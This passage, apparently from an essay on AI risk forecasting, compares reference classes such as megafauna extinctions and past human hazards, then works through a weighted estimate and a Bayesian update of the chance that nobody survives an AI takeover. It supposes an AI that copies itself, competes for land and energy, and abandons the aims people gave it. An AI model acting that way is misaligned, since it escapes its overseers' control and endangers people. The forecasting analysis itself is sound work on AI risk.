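| All species assessed by the IUCN | 0.5% | Since 1500 |
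| Mammals | About 6% (351 species) | The last 126,000 years |
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more | 81% | Mostly the last 50,000 years |
| Other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* left Africa | All | Mostly before 30,000 years ago |

The shares of species lost can mislead because they cover such different periods. Spread evenly over 500 centuries, the loss of 81% of the largest plant-eaters is about 0.3% of the surviving species per century, while the loss of 0.5% of assessed species since 1500 is about 0.1% per century. The ratio between the two losses falls from 150 to about 3. A sceptic could therefore accept the reference class that the worried side prefers and still give a low probability of extinction by 2100.

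An average per century is a doubtful measure because most of those centuries passed before people had reached the animals in question. A forecaster needs the time from the newcomer's arrival to the extinction, which in the cases here ranges from less than ten years for the Pacific snails to about 13,500 years for the Australian megafauna. An AI that could build factories and copy itself might work far faster than Stone Age hunters, but judging whether it would requires evidence about AI, which records of extinct mammals don't provide.

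A better way to choose comparison cases is to ask which causes of past extinctions an AI takeover would reproduce, rather than to rely on a shared label such as "more intelligent species". Those causes included habitat change across a species' whole range, slow breeding, predators that the victims had no defence against, and competition for the same food. An AI would not compete with people for food, but it might compete for land, water and energy, and it might change habitats on a scale that humans never have. However, it would at first depend on people to run its power stations, whereas human hunters did not depend on mammoths to survive.

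Kristen Saban, the biologist who led the study that Stolte describes, calls past extinctions "weak and unreliable predictors" of which groups are at risk today, because the causes have changed. Introduced predators on islands caused most past extinctions, while habitat loss on continents is the main threat now. If five centuries of extinctions are a poor guide to the next ones among the same animals, they are a poorer guide to what AI would do to humans. The record of volcanoes and plagues is also a weak guide to AI, because the cause is different.

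A forecaster who can't decide between two classes doesn't have to pick one. Suppose she wants the chance that nobody would survive an AI takeover. The record of human survival suggests 1% to her, and the cases of displacement suggest 50%. She gives a 90% chance that a takeover would be like the hazards humans have survived, and a 10% chance that it would be like the arrival of humans among large mammals. Her estimate is

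(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 5.9%.

Most of her estimate comes from displacement, the reference class she thinks is probably wrong. If she became certain that humans would survive anything resembling a past hazard, her estimate would fall only to 5%. If she doubled the weight on displacement to 20%, it would rise to 10.8%. She should therefore focus on refining the weights, although most of the evidence about human resilience bears on the 1% risk she assigns if AI resembles past hazards.

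The ordinary average is correct here because the weights are her own probabilities that each class is the right one. Some forecasters instead combine estimates by taking a weighted geometric mean of the odds, which would give her only 1.6%. That can be a sensible way to pool the opinions of several people.

She can use Bayes' rule to update the weights when she gets new evidence. Suppose she learned that machines could run mines, factories and power stations for years without human help, and judged this four times as likely if the displacement cases were the right guide as if they were not. The weight on displacement would rise from 10% to about 31%, and her estimate from 5.9% to about 16%. Evidence that AI systems reliably kept the aims people gave them, even when they had the chance to abandon those aims, would lower the weight on displacement.
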